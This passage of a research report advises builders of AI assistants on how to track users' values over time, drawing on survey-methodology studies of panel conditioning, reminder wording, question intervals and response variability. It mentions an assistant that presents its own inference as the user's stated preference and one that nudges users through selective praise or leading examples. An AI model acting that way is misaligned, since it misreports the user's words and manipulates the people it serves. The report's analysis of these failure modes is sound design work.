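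About 23 per cent of the selected people belonged to households that took part, and people who agree to interviews may already be keener on programmes. Bach and Eckman therefore compared everyone the institute had selected with everyone it had not, and attributed the whole difference to the minority it had interviewed. After the first wave, the groups differed by about 1 percentage point. Dividing by 0.23 gives an effect of a little over 4 points on people in interviewed households, and the researchers estimated 4.8 points with their full model. The effect was 6.4 points after the second wave and 7.5 after the third. The method assumes that an invitation letter alone does not change behaviour. The researchers also checked the years before the survey and found no difference between the groups.

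Almost two thirds of the final effect had appeared after one wave. This fits the prediction that the first interview has the largest effect, though the estimates have wide margins of error. The interviews had no detectable effect on whether people found work.

Meta-analyses put the average question-behaviour effect at a small size, and their estimates differ:

- Wood, Conner and colleagues, in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations.
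- Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, pooled 96 studies and found 0.14. The size of the effect depended significantly on a study's risk of bias.
- A 2015 meta-analysis of randomised trials on health behaviour found 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13. It also found signs of publication bias, which would make even this figure too high.

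If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to about 60 per cent, and an effect of 0.09 to about 54 per cent. The smallest estimate comes from the strictest selection of studies, so a figure near the bottom of the range is the better choice for a builder who needs one number for health behaviour. In the 2015 analysis, more intensive questioning had no larger effect than less intensive questioning. But the effect Bach and Eckman measured grew from wave to wave, so it is unclear how much repetition adds.

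Researchers also disagree about why the effect happens. One explanation is that a question makes an existing attitude easier to recall, so the attitude has more influence on what the person does. Another is that people predict they will do the respectable thing and then do it to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation, or for two others, one based on imagining the action and the other on how easy it is to think about. They found larger effects for socially desirable behaviour, which suggests that norms play some part.

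Being asked can also change what a person does without changing her values. Someone who joins a training course because an interviewer reminded her that it exists may want a job exactly as much as before. If an assistant asks our user in March whether she plans to apply for the senior post, and she applies in April, the reminder may be part of the reason.

The question-behaviour effect makes users' behaviour a weaker check on what they say, because asking about a behaviour can change whether people do it. If the assistant's question raised both her rating and her chance of applying, the two will agree, and builders may mistake that agreement for independent evidence that she has become more ambitious.

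### Learning which answers bring more questions

The remaining mechanisms can produce reporting change. One is that people learn to avoid answers that lead to further questions, as in Yan and Eckman's example of household purchases. NORC lists this among the ways that experience can make answers worse. Researchers have suspected that it explains otherwise puzzling declines in the reported number of jobs, size of social networks and use of toothpaste.

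Interviewers' behaviour, rather than conditioning, explains some of those declines. Das and colleagues cite van der Zouwen and van Tilburg, who found that it accounted for most of an apparent conditioning effect on reported social networks.

*Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repetition makes people answer more lazily in general. Members of a German online panel were randomly assigned to receive the same questions in all six waves or only in the last one, with waves either one month or about three months apart. The study measured how much people favoured the first option on a list, agreed with statements regardless of content, or said "don't know". These shortcuts appeared in every wave but did not become more or less common at either interval. Between 36 and 47 per cent of participants dropped out before the end, and if bored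 participants left first, the study underestimates any increase in these shortcuts.

When some answers lead to more work than others, as when a rating of 4 brings follow-up questions and a 6 does not, a user may start choosing answers that avoid the extra work. Her answers should then cluster on the ratings that require the least effort, while her answers to questions without follow-ups stay the same. If her ratings fall on all questions at once, tiredness or low mood is a better explanation.

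A user who gives a 6 to get job leads is also responding to consequences, but she is trying to gain something rather than avoid a chore. Such users should give high ratings wherever a high rating unlocks something useful, and they might stop if they could get the service without one.

### Remembering and repeating an earlier answer

A respondent who remembers her last answer can repeat it without thinking again, or stick to it to avoid seeming fickle. Her answers then look stable even if she has changed.

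Earlier studies, which Rettig and Struminskaya review, give a sense of how quickly memory fades. In one, about 70 per cent of people gave the same answer again after nine minutes, and about 40 per cent after two weeks. These figures overstate memory, because people also give the same answer when their opinion hasn't changed or when they happen to guess right. Rettig and Struminskaya therefore returned to members of a German panel after four months, asked whether they remembered their earlier answer, and then asked them to reproduce it or guess. The effect of memory is approximately

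share correct among those who say they remember − share correct among those who say they don't

The second share reflects stable opinions and luck. Far fewer people remembered their answers after four months than in studies that repeat a question within one survey. Those who could not reproduce their answer were usually off by one point on an 11-point scale. People remembered extreme answers better than moderate ones, so a user may keep repeating an extreme answer for longer than a moderate one, even if the underlying values are equally changeable.

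A monthly question falls between the two-week and four-month intervals, so some users will remember what they said. Pennay and colleagues call the resulting lack of change in answers "freezing". On average, their respondents gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of 28 questions. On the questions with five-point scales, people most often repeated the second-strongest form of agreement. Some of them surely had settled opinions, but others may have been repeating themselves or choosing the safe, mildly positive option out of habit.

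### Becoming more candid

People may reveal more as they come to trust whoever is asking. In *Does repeated measurement improve income data quality?*, Fisher (2017) found that a second interview raised average reported monthly income by £142, or 8 per cent. About a third of the rise came from reminding people of their earlier answers. Fisher attributes the rest to changes in how people report, and found that their confidence in the survey's confidentiality grew over the same period. This supports the idea that trust led people to report more, but doesn't prove it.

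*Respondent Conditioning in Online Panel Surveys*, which reports two field experiments, argues that conditioning is not purely a source of error, because people learn the rules of the interview. A user may likewise learn that "advancement" on the assistant's scale covers pay and responsibility as well as job titles. If she then changes a 4 to a 6 because she now understands the question, the later answer is the better one.

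Our user might have wanted promotion all along and been embarrassed to say so in January. If so, her other sensitive answers should also become franker around July, and she should decline fewer questions. She might also correct her account of the past, for example by mentioning that her firm passed her over for promotion two years ago. New ambition wouldn't change her account of earlier events, so such corrections are a useful sign of candour.

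Users may become more candid with an assistant for several reasons, including months of friendly conversation and a clear privacy policy. A leak or an awkward reference to a private matter could instead make a user stop discussing a subject, and a program might conclude that she no longer cared about it.

### Giving the approved answer

People also adjust their answers towards what they think others approve of. Pennay and colleagues suggest that flattering answers became slightly more common in their panel because members grew attached to it and wanted to be good members. In the same data, a person's first answer was one of the main predictors of how much that person's answers later changed. Some of this pattern would appear even without social pressure, because a person who starts with an unflattering answer can only move towards a flattering one.

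An assistant can add to the pressure by how it reacts. If it congratulates our user whenever she talks about her ambitions but responds neutrally when she says she wants more free time, she learns which answer earns praise. Her replies to the assistant should then shift towards that answer. The answers she gives elsewhere, such as to a friend or on an anonymous form, should shift less.

The same pressure can also change the person. Bach and Eckman suggest that some respondents were embarrassed to report that they had not joined a programme, so they joined one before the next interview. The official records show that some respondents changed their behaviour rather than giving a false answer, which would have been reporting change.

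### Different mechanisms, same trace

A builder who finds one of these traces in a user's record usually can't tell which mechanism caused it. If our user's career rating becomes steadier, she may have thought it through or she may be repeating a number she remembers. Timing her replies wouldn't help, because both a firm opinion and a remembered number produce quick answers. If she stops saying "don't know", she may have formed a view, or she may have noticed that "don't know" leads to more questions. A move from the middle of the scale towards one end could come from further thought, candour or a wish for approval.

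Even good records don't always show why interviews change people's behaviour. Bach and Eckman showed that the interviews changed behaviour, but couldn't tell whether this was because they raised awareness of the programmes or because they embarrassed people. Das and colleagues mention a study by Sharpe and Gilbert in which scores on a depression questionnaire shifted when people retook it a week later. Sharpe and Gilbert offered three explanations: a wish to look good, the effect of mood on thinking, and closer attention to one's own feelings after the first test.

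The table lists the traces each mechanism would leave in an assistant's records. Several are predictions that nobody has tested on an assistant's users.

| Mechanism | Trace in the data | What has changed | What else leaves a similar trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further thought | Fewer "don't know" answers; quicker, steadier and more extreme answers, mostly early on | The person | Remembered answers, candour |
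| Looking things up | Better knowledge, followed by new preferences on the same subject | The person | Learning from the news or from friends |
| A question that prompts action | A purchase, application or similar step soon after the question | The person's behaviour, perhaps without any change in values | Outside change |
| Avoiding follow-up questions | Fewer of the answers that bring extra questions, with other answers unaffected | Only the answer | A real loss of interest in that subject |
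| Seeking a useful result | High ratings wherever they unlock a service | Only the answer | A real gain in interest |
| Repeating a remembered answer | Identical answers, especially extreme ones | Neither, or the person has changed and the answer hides it | A firm opinion |
| Growing candour | Franker answers on several sensitive subjects, fewer refusals, corrected facts about the past | Only the answer | Further thought, outside change |
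| Learning what the question means | A one-time shift on one question, with related answers unaffected | Only the answer | A sudden outside change |
| Seeking approval | Answers drift towards whatever earns praise | Usually only the answer, but sometimes behaviour too | Further thought, assistant influence |

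## Choosing what to ask, how often, and whether to show past answers

The builder partly controls how strongly these mechanisms affect a user by deciding whether to ask, how often, how to word the question, and whether to show the user her earlier answer. Survey researchers have run good experiments on showing earlier answers, though mostly with questions of fact. The evidence on the other choices is weaker.

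### Asking or inferring

An assistant can learn that our user cares about her career by asking her, or by noticing that she reads job advertisements at lunch. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, argue that questions give users more say. Questions can also clarify what past behaviour doesn't show, such as what someone wants given their mood or company that day. Inferring our user's values from her behaviour avoids the risk that asking will change them, but she can't object to a mistaken conclusion she has never seen.

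Assistants also apply what they infer about a user in contexts where it doesn't belong. Li and colleagues tested whether assistants could learn from users' reactions how those users wanted to be helped, such as whether to check before sending a message. Their four simulated users, based on characters from American television comedies, wanted different treatment at work and in private life in 18 of 56 cases. Memory systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better than an assistant with no memory. A memory kept in files did better, but the assistant then applied preferences outside the context they came from. In a real product, this failure would lead to a burst of corrections whenever the assistant applied a user's work preferences to their family life.

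The assistant can infer everyday tastes from behaviour, since a wrong guess does little harm. Asking is better when the same behaviour fits several motives and a mistake would have serious consequences. The assistant should label guesses as guesses in its user model and keep the evidence for them, so that the user can delete them.

### When a question is worth its cost

Assistants can easily ask too many questions. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, report that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, asked shoppers a median of nine clarifying questions. They blame the common assumption that users can answer anything, because under that assumption the best strategy is to ask many questions.

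An assistant should ask a question when the expected benefit to later decisions exceeds the burden on the user plus the expected harm from changing the user's answer by asking.

Suppose the assistant last asked our user about career advancement in January, and is deciding in July whether to ask again. The numbers here are invented, and the unit is minutes of her time. The assistant assumes a 5 per cent chance each month that her priorities have really shifted, so the chance of a shift over six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26.5 per cent. An outdated rating would spoil about 20 later decisions, such as which job leads to send and which evenings to keep free. Each would take her 2 minutes to put right, or 40 minutes in all. If the question would reveal a real shift 70 per cent of the time, then

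expected gain = 0.265 × 0.7 × 40 ≈ 7.4 minutes

The interruption and the answer take 2 minutes. The assistant also allows a 5 per cent chance that being asked will alter her answer enough to spoil the same 20 decisions:

expected cost = 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 minutes

The assistant should therefore ask. A month after the last question, the gain would have been only 0.05 × 0.7 × 40 = 1.4 minutes, and it should not have asked. The gain and the drawbacks of asking balance at about three months, so a monthly career question is hard to justify.

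The least certain figure is the 5 per cent chance that asking changes the answer. The German experiment with weekly surveys measured average shifts across a population, and no study gives the risk for one person. The July decision doesn't depend much on this figure, because asking is still worthwhile unless the chance exceeds about 13 per cent. The calculation also ignores false alarms, where a bad week produces a misleading answer. Asking then does harm, so a builder should lower the estimated gain to account for this.

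Asking a user every quarter whether she is still happy in her marriage could do damage that no amount of saved time would justify, so the assistant should leave that subject for her to raise. Asking can also have welcome effects. Hillygus and Snell cite a study in which mothers were more likely to have their children vaccinated after researchers asked about the children's immunisations. But a builder who counts such effects as benefits has started using questions to steer people, and should tell them so.

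### How far apart to ask

The rule suggests an average interval. Shorter intervals catch a change sooner, but more users will remember what they said last time. Rettig and Struminskaya judge that risk low after four months. They also cite a study by McKelvie which suggests that a shorter gap may be enough. McKelvie told some people to reuse their earlier answers and others not to, and after 17 to 25 days the instruction made hardly any difference to how consistent the answers were. Alwin suggested waiting two years to rule out memory altogether, but that is too long for an assistant that has to plan next week.

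Longer intervals between questions miss changes, and the user can't reliably fill in the gaps afterwards. Jaspers and co-workers asked people what their attitudes had been more than ten years earlier, and found that they adjusted their memories to fit their present views. Six months is much shorter, but asking a user to recall their attitude from six months ago is still a poor substitute for having asked at the time.

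If an assistant asks too often, the user will probably start giving quick, identical answers and then skip questions. If it asks too rarely, the user will keep having to correct it before it asks.

If the question always arrives on the first of the month, she can prepare for it, and it may always follow payday or a meeting with her manager. Drawing each interval at random, say from 10 to 16 weeks, avoids both problems, though this argument rests on common sense, not an experiment. Her mood shouldn't set the timing, because asking about her job whenever she sounds miserable will make her answers more negative. The assistant may reasonably ask an extra question after a major event, such as the creation of the senior post, as long as it stores the answer separately from the regular series.

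Users also differ in how much they want to be asked. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, treat the frequency and assertiveness of questions as settings that software can adjust. They studied 12 people using AI-generated interfaces with built-in questions about how the interface should look and work. Reactions to these questions varied more from person to person than from task to task, which is a reason to let each user choose how often the assistant asks. A three-day follow-up found that people's wishes about being asked became more definite with use, but it had only three participants and can't show what happens over six months.

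### Reading the old answer back

An assistant that says "you told me that you prefer X" is doing what survey researchers call *dependent interviewing*, or using a person's earlier answer in the next interview. In the *proactive* form, the interviewer reads out the old answer and then asks about the present. In the *reactive* form, the interviewer asks the question again without mentioning the old answer, then asks about any difference between the two answers.

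Surveys show respondents their past answers because people asked without them appear to change more than they really do. Hillygus and Snell describe how respondents report few changes within the period that one interview covers, and many at the point where that period meets the next. Collins guessed that two thirds to three quarters of the change in some monthly employment statistics was spurious.

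Reminding people of their earlier answers considerably reduces the change they report. Al Baghal (2016), in *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors on Reporting*, used the Innovation Panel, a British survey for testing methods. When the survey asked questions afresh, 22.6 per cent of answers differed from the previous year's. With reminders, 11.3 per cent of people reported a change, and only 7.6 per cent gave a different answer when asked for the details. The two methods were used in different years, so reminders may not explain the whole drop.

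Al Baghal did vary the wording of the reminder at random, and it mattered when an interviewer was present. Face to face, "Has that changed?" led to reports of change 19.9 per cent of the time, against 9.1 per cent for "Is that still the same?" Many people who reported a change then repeated their old answer, so the rates at which answers actually changed were closer, at 9.3 and 7.2 per cent. On the web, the two wordings led to reports of change at similar rates, 6.8 and 6.4 per cent. Wording may therefore need more care in a voice assistant than in a text one.

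In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) randomly assigned 1,325 people in a German telephone survey to answer questions about jobs and benefits either without a reminder of their earlier answers or with one of four kinds of reminder, then checked the answers against official records. Every reminder reduced reported change. Two of them, "Is that still the case?" and "Has that changed?", also helped people whose job or benefit had continued report it correctly in both years. But under every wording, including the question without a reminder, people who had started a job or benefit between the interviews most often gave answers implying they had had it all along. Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is that still the case?"

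A reminder could also create *false stability*, where people confirm an old answer that no longer holds. Jäckle and Eckman found no sign that people said yes just to save effort. In *Dependent Interviewing*, Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2021) used a change in the Dutch Labour Force Survey, which stopped using reminders for people who joined from 2010. Reminders had roughly halved the odds that someone on a temporary contract would misreport it as permanent, and they did not significantly increase repeated errors. However, people repeated an error more than 99 per cent of the time even without a reminder, so there was almost no room for an increase.

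Another Dutch experiment, on income, suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders tested reminders over four waves. According to Al Baghal, they found that errors were more strongly correlated over time when people heard their earlier answers.

The most worrying evidence comes from a processing mistake in a German panel, described by Eggs and Jäckle (2015) in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*. Interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving a benefit at the last interview, when those households had said it had ended. Almost 70 per cent didn't object. Official records showed that the reminder was sometimes right, because the household had misreported the first time. But among the 280 households for which the records proved it wrong, 64.3 per cent still didn't object.

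Eggs and Jäckle found no link between accepting the mistake and signs of boredom or laziness. People were most likely to accept it when their history was hard to remember. Among those whose benefit had stopped one to three months before the earlier interview, 80 per cent accepted the mistake, compared with 48 per cent of those whose benefit had stopped at least 14 months before. Of those who accepted the mistake, 12 per cent then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1 per cent of those who corrected it.

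An assistant could make the same mistake routinely. It might say "You told me that you prefer quiet hotels" when it only inferred this from two bookings. The German question also took the false answer for granted, by asking until when the benefit had continued. "Since you prefer quiet hotels, shall I book this one?" takes the preference for granted in the same way. If the user says yes because she likes the price, the assistant may record its guess as a preference she stated and confirmed.

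Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions. Al Baghal's questions included two judgements, about people's own health and whether they would like to move, and reminders affected these much like the factual questions, but two questions are a weak basis for conclusions about values. There is no record of a user's values to check answers against, so a builder who sees fewer changes after introducing reminders can't tell whether the reminders removed noise or hid real changes. The German accident suggests that people accept mistakes most readily when their own past is muddled, and a user whose priorities are shifting may be in that position.

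It therefore makes sense to treat three kinds of entry differently:

- For facts and standing instructions, such as a diet or permission to send emails, the assistant should read back her own words with their date and ask "Is that still the case?"
- For values, it should ask afresh, save the answer, and only then show her the earlier one. She can correct a slip or explain the difference, and the assistant keeps an answer that the reminder hasn't affected.
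- For its own guesses, it should say that it is guessing and what the guess is based on.

One sign of false stability would be a user who keeps answering only "yes" while their actions or passing remarks suggest a different answer. An occasional fresh question helps to check for this. Longer replies are also informative, because *When change matters* found that respondents in a British panel tended to interrupt or elaborate on reminders when their circumstances had changed. If a user replies "yes, well, mostly", the assistant should find out more before it renews the entry.

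The look of the reminder may matter too. In an early study by Kim and colleagues, ten people commented on generated interfaces, and some said that a polished design discouraged them from thinking of changes. One said that after seeing it, "my thinking converged on it". A polished summary of someone's values could have the same effect, so it should look like a draft with an obvious way to edit it.

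### Wording

Every question about values should offer "no settled view" as an answer. Binswanger and colleagues found that novices use such an option most. Without it, a new user may pick 4 because it is in the middle, and a later 6 then looks like a rise. The assistant should store "no settled view" separately from a 4 and from a refusal. Some users will choose it to get the question over with. That is probably the reason if they choose it mostly at the end of long check-ins, on subjects they talk about freely elsewhere.

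Each answer should also lead to the same number of follow-up questions. Reactive reminders break this rule because they query the user only when her answer changes, so she may learn that repeating her earlier answer is quicker. The assistant can avoid this by asking "What was behind your answer?" whether or not the rating has changed. If fewer ratings change soon after the assistant introduces a new follow-up, the user may be repeating answers to avoid it.

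A language model tends to rephrase a question each time, which makes answers hard to compare. Hillygus and Snell note that small differences in wording, and even in question order, can shift answers. The few questions that track a value over time should therefore keep the same wording and order, while the rest of the conversation can vary. If the company has to revise one of these questions, it can give the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users, as survey researchers do. Comparing the groups shows how much the new wording shifts answers on average. Without such a test, if many users' ratings jump in the week of the revision, the new wording is the likely cause.

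The system built by Montazeralghaem and colleagues asks general questions before specific ones and stores each question with its answer in the user profile. Both practices are worth copying, although they tested the system only on simulated film viewers. They found that storing the questions helped the system avoid repeating itself. It also lets anyone who reads the record later see what question a "yes" answered.

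### Preferences the user does not have yet

All this assumes that the user has a preference to report. Saracay and colleagues argue that people often don't, and that assistants should help them form one. They divide product features into three types. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge an *experience feature*, and an explanation before they can judge a *credence feature*, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics.

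In a test of this approach, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. None could answer all ten questions without help. Participants stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. This standard was easy to meet, because any written answer counted and nobody checked whether the preference lasted until the next day.

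Saracay and colleagues then built a test with simulated shoppers who can recognise the right item only if the assistant has taught them enough. None of five leading models scored above 56 per cent in any product category. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 94.3 per cent when given the full preferences in advance and 27.6 per cent after five turns of conversation. The models could search well enough but taught the shoppers too little. The simulated shoppers never forget or revise a preference once they form it, so the test can't show what would happen over months.

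Help of this kind can be what a user needs, but it can also change her. *AcCoRD* (2026), another test with simulated shoppers, includes preferences for unusual options that a user would be unlikely to think of and that surface only when something triggers them. With a real person, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had uncovered such a preference or created it. Kim and colleagues' ten participants requested 332 changes once the researchers prompted them, but they might have been content without many of those changes.

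The assistant should therefore ask for our user's view before offering examples or an explanation, and record "no settled view" if that is her answer. It can then offer that help, preferably covering more than one side, and save any new preference along with what it showed her. If she later says that the treatment of farm animals matters to her, the record will show that the view is new and that the assistant had a part in it. If her new preferences regularly match the first example the assistant lists, it is persuading her rather than just helping her form a view.

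### A six-month schedule for one user

The schedule below applies these choices to our user, with 21 questions in seven short check-ins. After an early repeat, the assistant spaces career ratings at random intervals of 10 to 16 weeks. It could also pick some minor topics at random, which would later help trace causes. It skips any question she has already answered in conversation, except the fixed ratings.

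| Week | Questions | Earlier answer shown? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diet, working hours, and whom the assistant may email without checking. Importance of career advancement and of free time, each from 1 to 7 or "no settled view". | None stored yet | Many early decisions depend on these answers. |
| 4 | The same two ratings, word for word. | No | This gives a first idea of how much her answers vary when little has changed. The rule alone would not justify it. |
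| 9 | How much the treatment of farm animals matters to her. If she has no settled view, the assistant records that before offering any information. | None stored yet | The assistant is about to take over her grocery orders. |
| 14 | The two ratings, then "What was behind your answers?", whatever she has said. | Only after she has answered | Regular check, 10 weeks after the last. |
| 18 | Diet, working hours and email permissions: "In week 1 you told me this. Is that still the case?" | Yes, in her own words | Mistakes here are costly, and she can easily spot them. |
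| 22 | Three of the assistant's guesses about her tastes, labelled as guesses. | Yes, with the evidence | She has had no other chance to correct them. |
| 26 | The two ratings and the same open question, then the question about farm animals. | Only after she has answered | Regular check, 12 weeks after the last. Four months have passed since she first considered farm animals. |

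## Measuring how much answers vary when nothing has changed

The early repeat in week 4 of that schedule shows how much our user's ratings vary while her values stay the same. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a rise from 4 to 6 is large. A two-point rise means a lot if someone's ratings rarely move, but very little if they vary between 3 and 6 from week to week.

Suppose each rating differs from her settled view by a random error with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1 point. If she rounds to whole points, two of her ratings will differ by two points or more about 30 per cent of the time, even though her view hasn't changed. With a standard deviation of half a point, this falls to about 5 per cent.

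The invented figures from the July decision show how much this matters. They gave a 26.5 per cent chance that her priorities had really shifted in six months, and a 70 per cent chance that the question would reveal a shift. If "reveal" means a move of two points or more, then with the larger error

share of such moves that are real = (0.265 × 0.7) / (0.265 × 0.7 + 0.735 × 0.30) ≈ 0.46

More than half of the changes the assistant acted on would be false alarms, compared with 16 per cent with the smaller error. False alarms also add up across questions. An assistant that tracks 20 values, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm per round.

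### Repeating a question the same day and days later

A builder can measure baseline variation by asking a user the same question twice in one sitting and again some days later. Within one sitting, her mood and circumstances are the same, so any disagreement comes from slips, vague wording or near-indifference between the options. After several days, mood, tiredness and the week's events also affect her answer. If most of the variation already appears within a sitting, the builder should rewrite the question. If it appears only between days, the question is fine but an answer from a single day is unreliable.

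When a question is repeated on the same day, people remember their first answer, so their answers look more consistent than they should. Repetition is easier to disguise with choices than with ratings. The assistant could offer our user two possible weeks, one with an evening course and one with free evenings, and show them again later with the details in a different order.

The longer gap should be too short for much real change. At the 5 per cent a month assumed earlier, her priorities have about a 3.5 per cent chance of shifting between weeks 1 and 4, so nearly all the movement between those check-ins is passing variation. If d is the difference between two answers to the same question, then

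error = √(average of d² ÷ 2)

If her rating of advancement changes by 1 point and her rating of free time stays the same, the estimate is √(0.5 ÷ 2) = 0.5 points. But two pairs of answers are far too few, because under the usual statistical assumptions the true error could be from half to six times the estimate. Ten pairs narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.75 times the estimate, but any user would find it tedious to supply that many in her first month.

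The company can estimate the typical error for a question by asking several thousand users that question twice. It can use this figure as the starting estimate for each new user, then adjust it as she answers repeated questions herself. This works badly for users whose answers vary much more than average.

### How often people repeat their own answers

Researchers who build AI simulations of real people have recently published useful baselines for how well people reproduce their own answers. They need these baselines before they can fault a simulation for getting a person's answers wrong.

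Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, then asked them again about two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. The researchers note that few of these attitudes should change in two weeks, so most of the differences are probably temporary variation.

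On 132 of the questions, individual answers matched 78.8 per cent of the time, while the average answer shifted by only 0.03 standard deviations. Stable averages can therefore hide a lot of change in individual answers.

People answer some questions much more consistently than others. The item-by-item results imply that about 95 per cent of people repeated their view on legalising marijuana, but only about 70 per cent repeated how satisfied they were with their job. The job question offers more options, which explains part of the gap. Personality scores were very steady, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two dates, but each score averages at least eight questions, so the errors partly cancel. In games played for real money, people's two sets of choices differed by 0.21 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for random guesses. Builders can get a steadier measure of a value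 by asking more than one question about it.

In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans repeated 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgement and decision-making, after two to four weeks. Their average consistency was 81.72 per cent. Near misses earned partial credit, so the scoring was more generous than that behind Park and colleagues' similar-looking figure. On a seven-point scale, a move from 4 to 6 would score 67 per cent, and someone who picked both answers at random would average 62 per cent. A builder who borrows a published baseline therefore needs to check how it was scored.

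*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) evaluates AI-generated survey respondents against a reliability benchmark of 0.78, an intraclass correlation pooled from published studies of people. The benchmark is an average over many instruments, so it is a weak guide to the reliability of any particular question.

People's answers can change with the format of the question, even in one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four AI models at once, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. What people said they preferred matched what they did, such as which model they spoke to first, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. An assistant that compares a user's ratings in January with their behaviour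 in July will therefore find changes caused by the switch in method.

The same participants looked far steadier when Kirk and colleagues showed them their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier. About 92 per cent agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 46.8 per cent chose to edit it. People may hold general principles more firmly than opinions about particular conversations. But seeing their old answers may also have made participants appear more consistent than they were, so the 92 per cent figure isn't a baseline for answers given without a reminder.

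Simulated users are a poor baseline for how much real users' answers vary. Park and colleagues ran their simulations twice and found that those built on Claude Opus 5.5 gave far more consistent answers than the real participants did, on every instrument. Simulations built on the older GPT-4o were about as inconsistent as people. A builder who tests a change detector on overly consistent simulated users will set the threshold too low, and the detector will raise false alarms about real users.

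### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

The most thorough study of this kind of variation concerns moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, expected years of life gained, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

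Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients in random positions so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions.

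Keswani and colleagues repeated some comparisons between two patients and counted how often each participant departed from their own most common choice. On average, participants did so about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. This rate was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and higher where the features were more evenly split.

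These percentages understate how unsteady people were. Someone who tossed a coin would depart from their usual choice only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time, because whichever patient came up more often counts as the usual choice. If everyone departed from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time, an assistant that asked the same question twice would get different answers 32 per cent of the time.

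People were less consistent when the two options were close by their own standards, when they weighed more features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate. That is true, but it doesn't show that people changed their minds. If someone is nearly indifferent between two patients, even a small random error can reverse their choice.

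The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how closely each person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12). They then sorted participants into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted models were each more or less steady than the median.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
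|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Also came to rely more on their most important feature, from a more complex start |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Weighed many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

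Because the split is at the median, half the participants count as unsteady on each measure, however steady people are in general, so the table can't show how common instability is. It suggests that a single number for "how much this user varies" would hide differences that matter. For example, someone in the third row contradicts herself on hard cases but has stable priorities, so an assistant could keep using its old model of her.

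Prediction was worst for people who were unsteady on both measures. Neural networks trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were steady on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict people who contradict themselves. The trend over time is more useful to a builder. For the last group, individual models trained on session 1, 3 or 4 became less accurate as participants answered more questions after the training data ended. Constant noise would make a model equally inaccurate throughout, so the decline suggests that people's priorities or level of effort were changing.

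Keswani and colleagues say their data can't show why people came to rely on one feature. They may have been tired and taking a short cut, in which case an assistant should ignore the later sessions. Or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should trust those sessions. The researchers call this "a fundamental limitation of choice-based preference learning" and want future studies to collect people's reasons as well.

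Asking people for their reasons has problems too. Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. People with steady answers showed the widest gap between these scores and the importance inferred from their choices. They said they used more features than their choices suggested.

Panel conditioning could also explain the simplification. By the end of a third session, participants had compared 180 pairs of patients, and this practice could have taught them a simple rule. The study had no comparison group that skipped the early sessions, so the effects of practice can't be distinguished from those of time. Participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over days rather than months. Those who dropped out may also have answered less consistently than those who stayed.

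### Ratings before and after 470 planned events

A second dataset covers everyday preferences over a longer period. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected it for *HorizonBench*, which tests whether AI models detect changes in a simulated user's preferences, something they often fail to do. To make the test more realistic, its designers needed to know how often life events change people's preferences.

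In the study, 160 people took seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from food and daily rhythms to risk and work style, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

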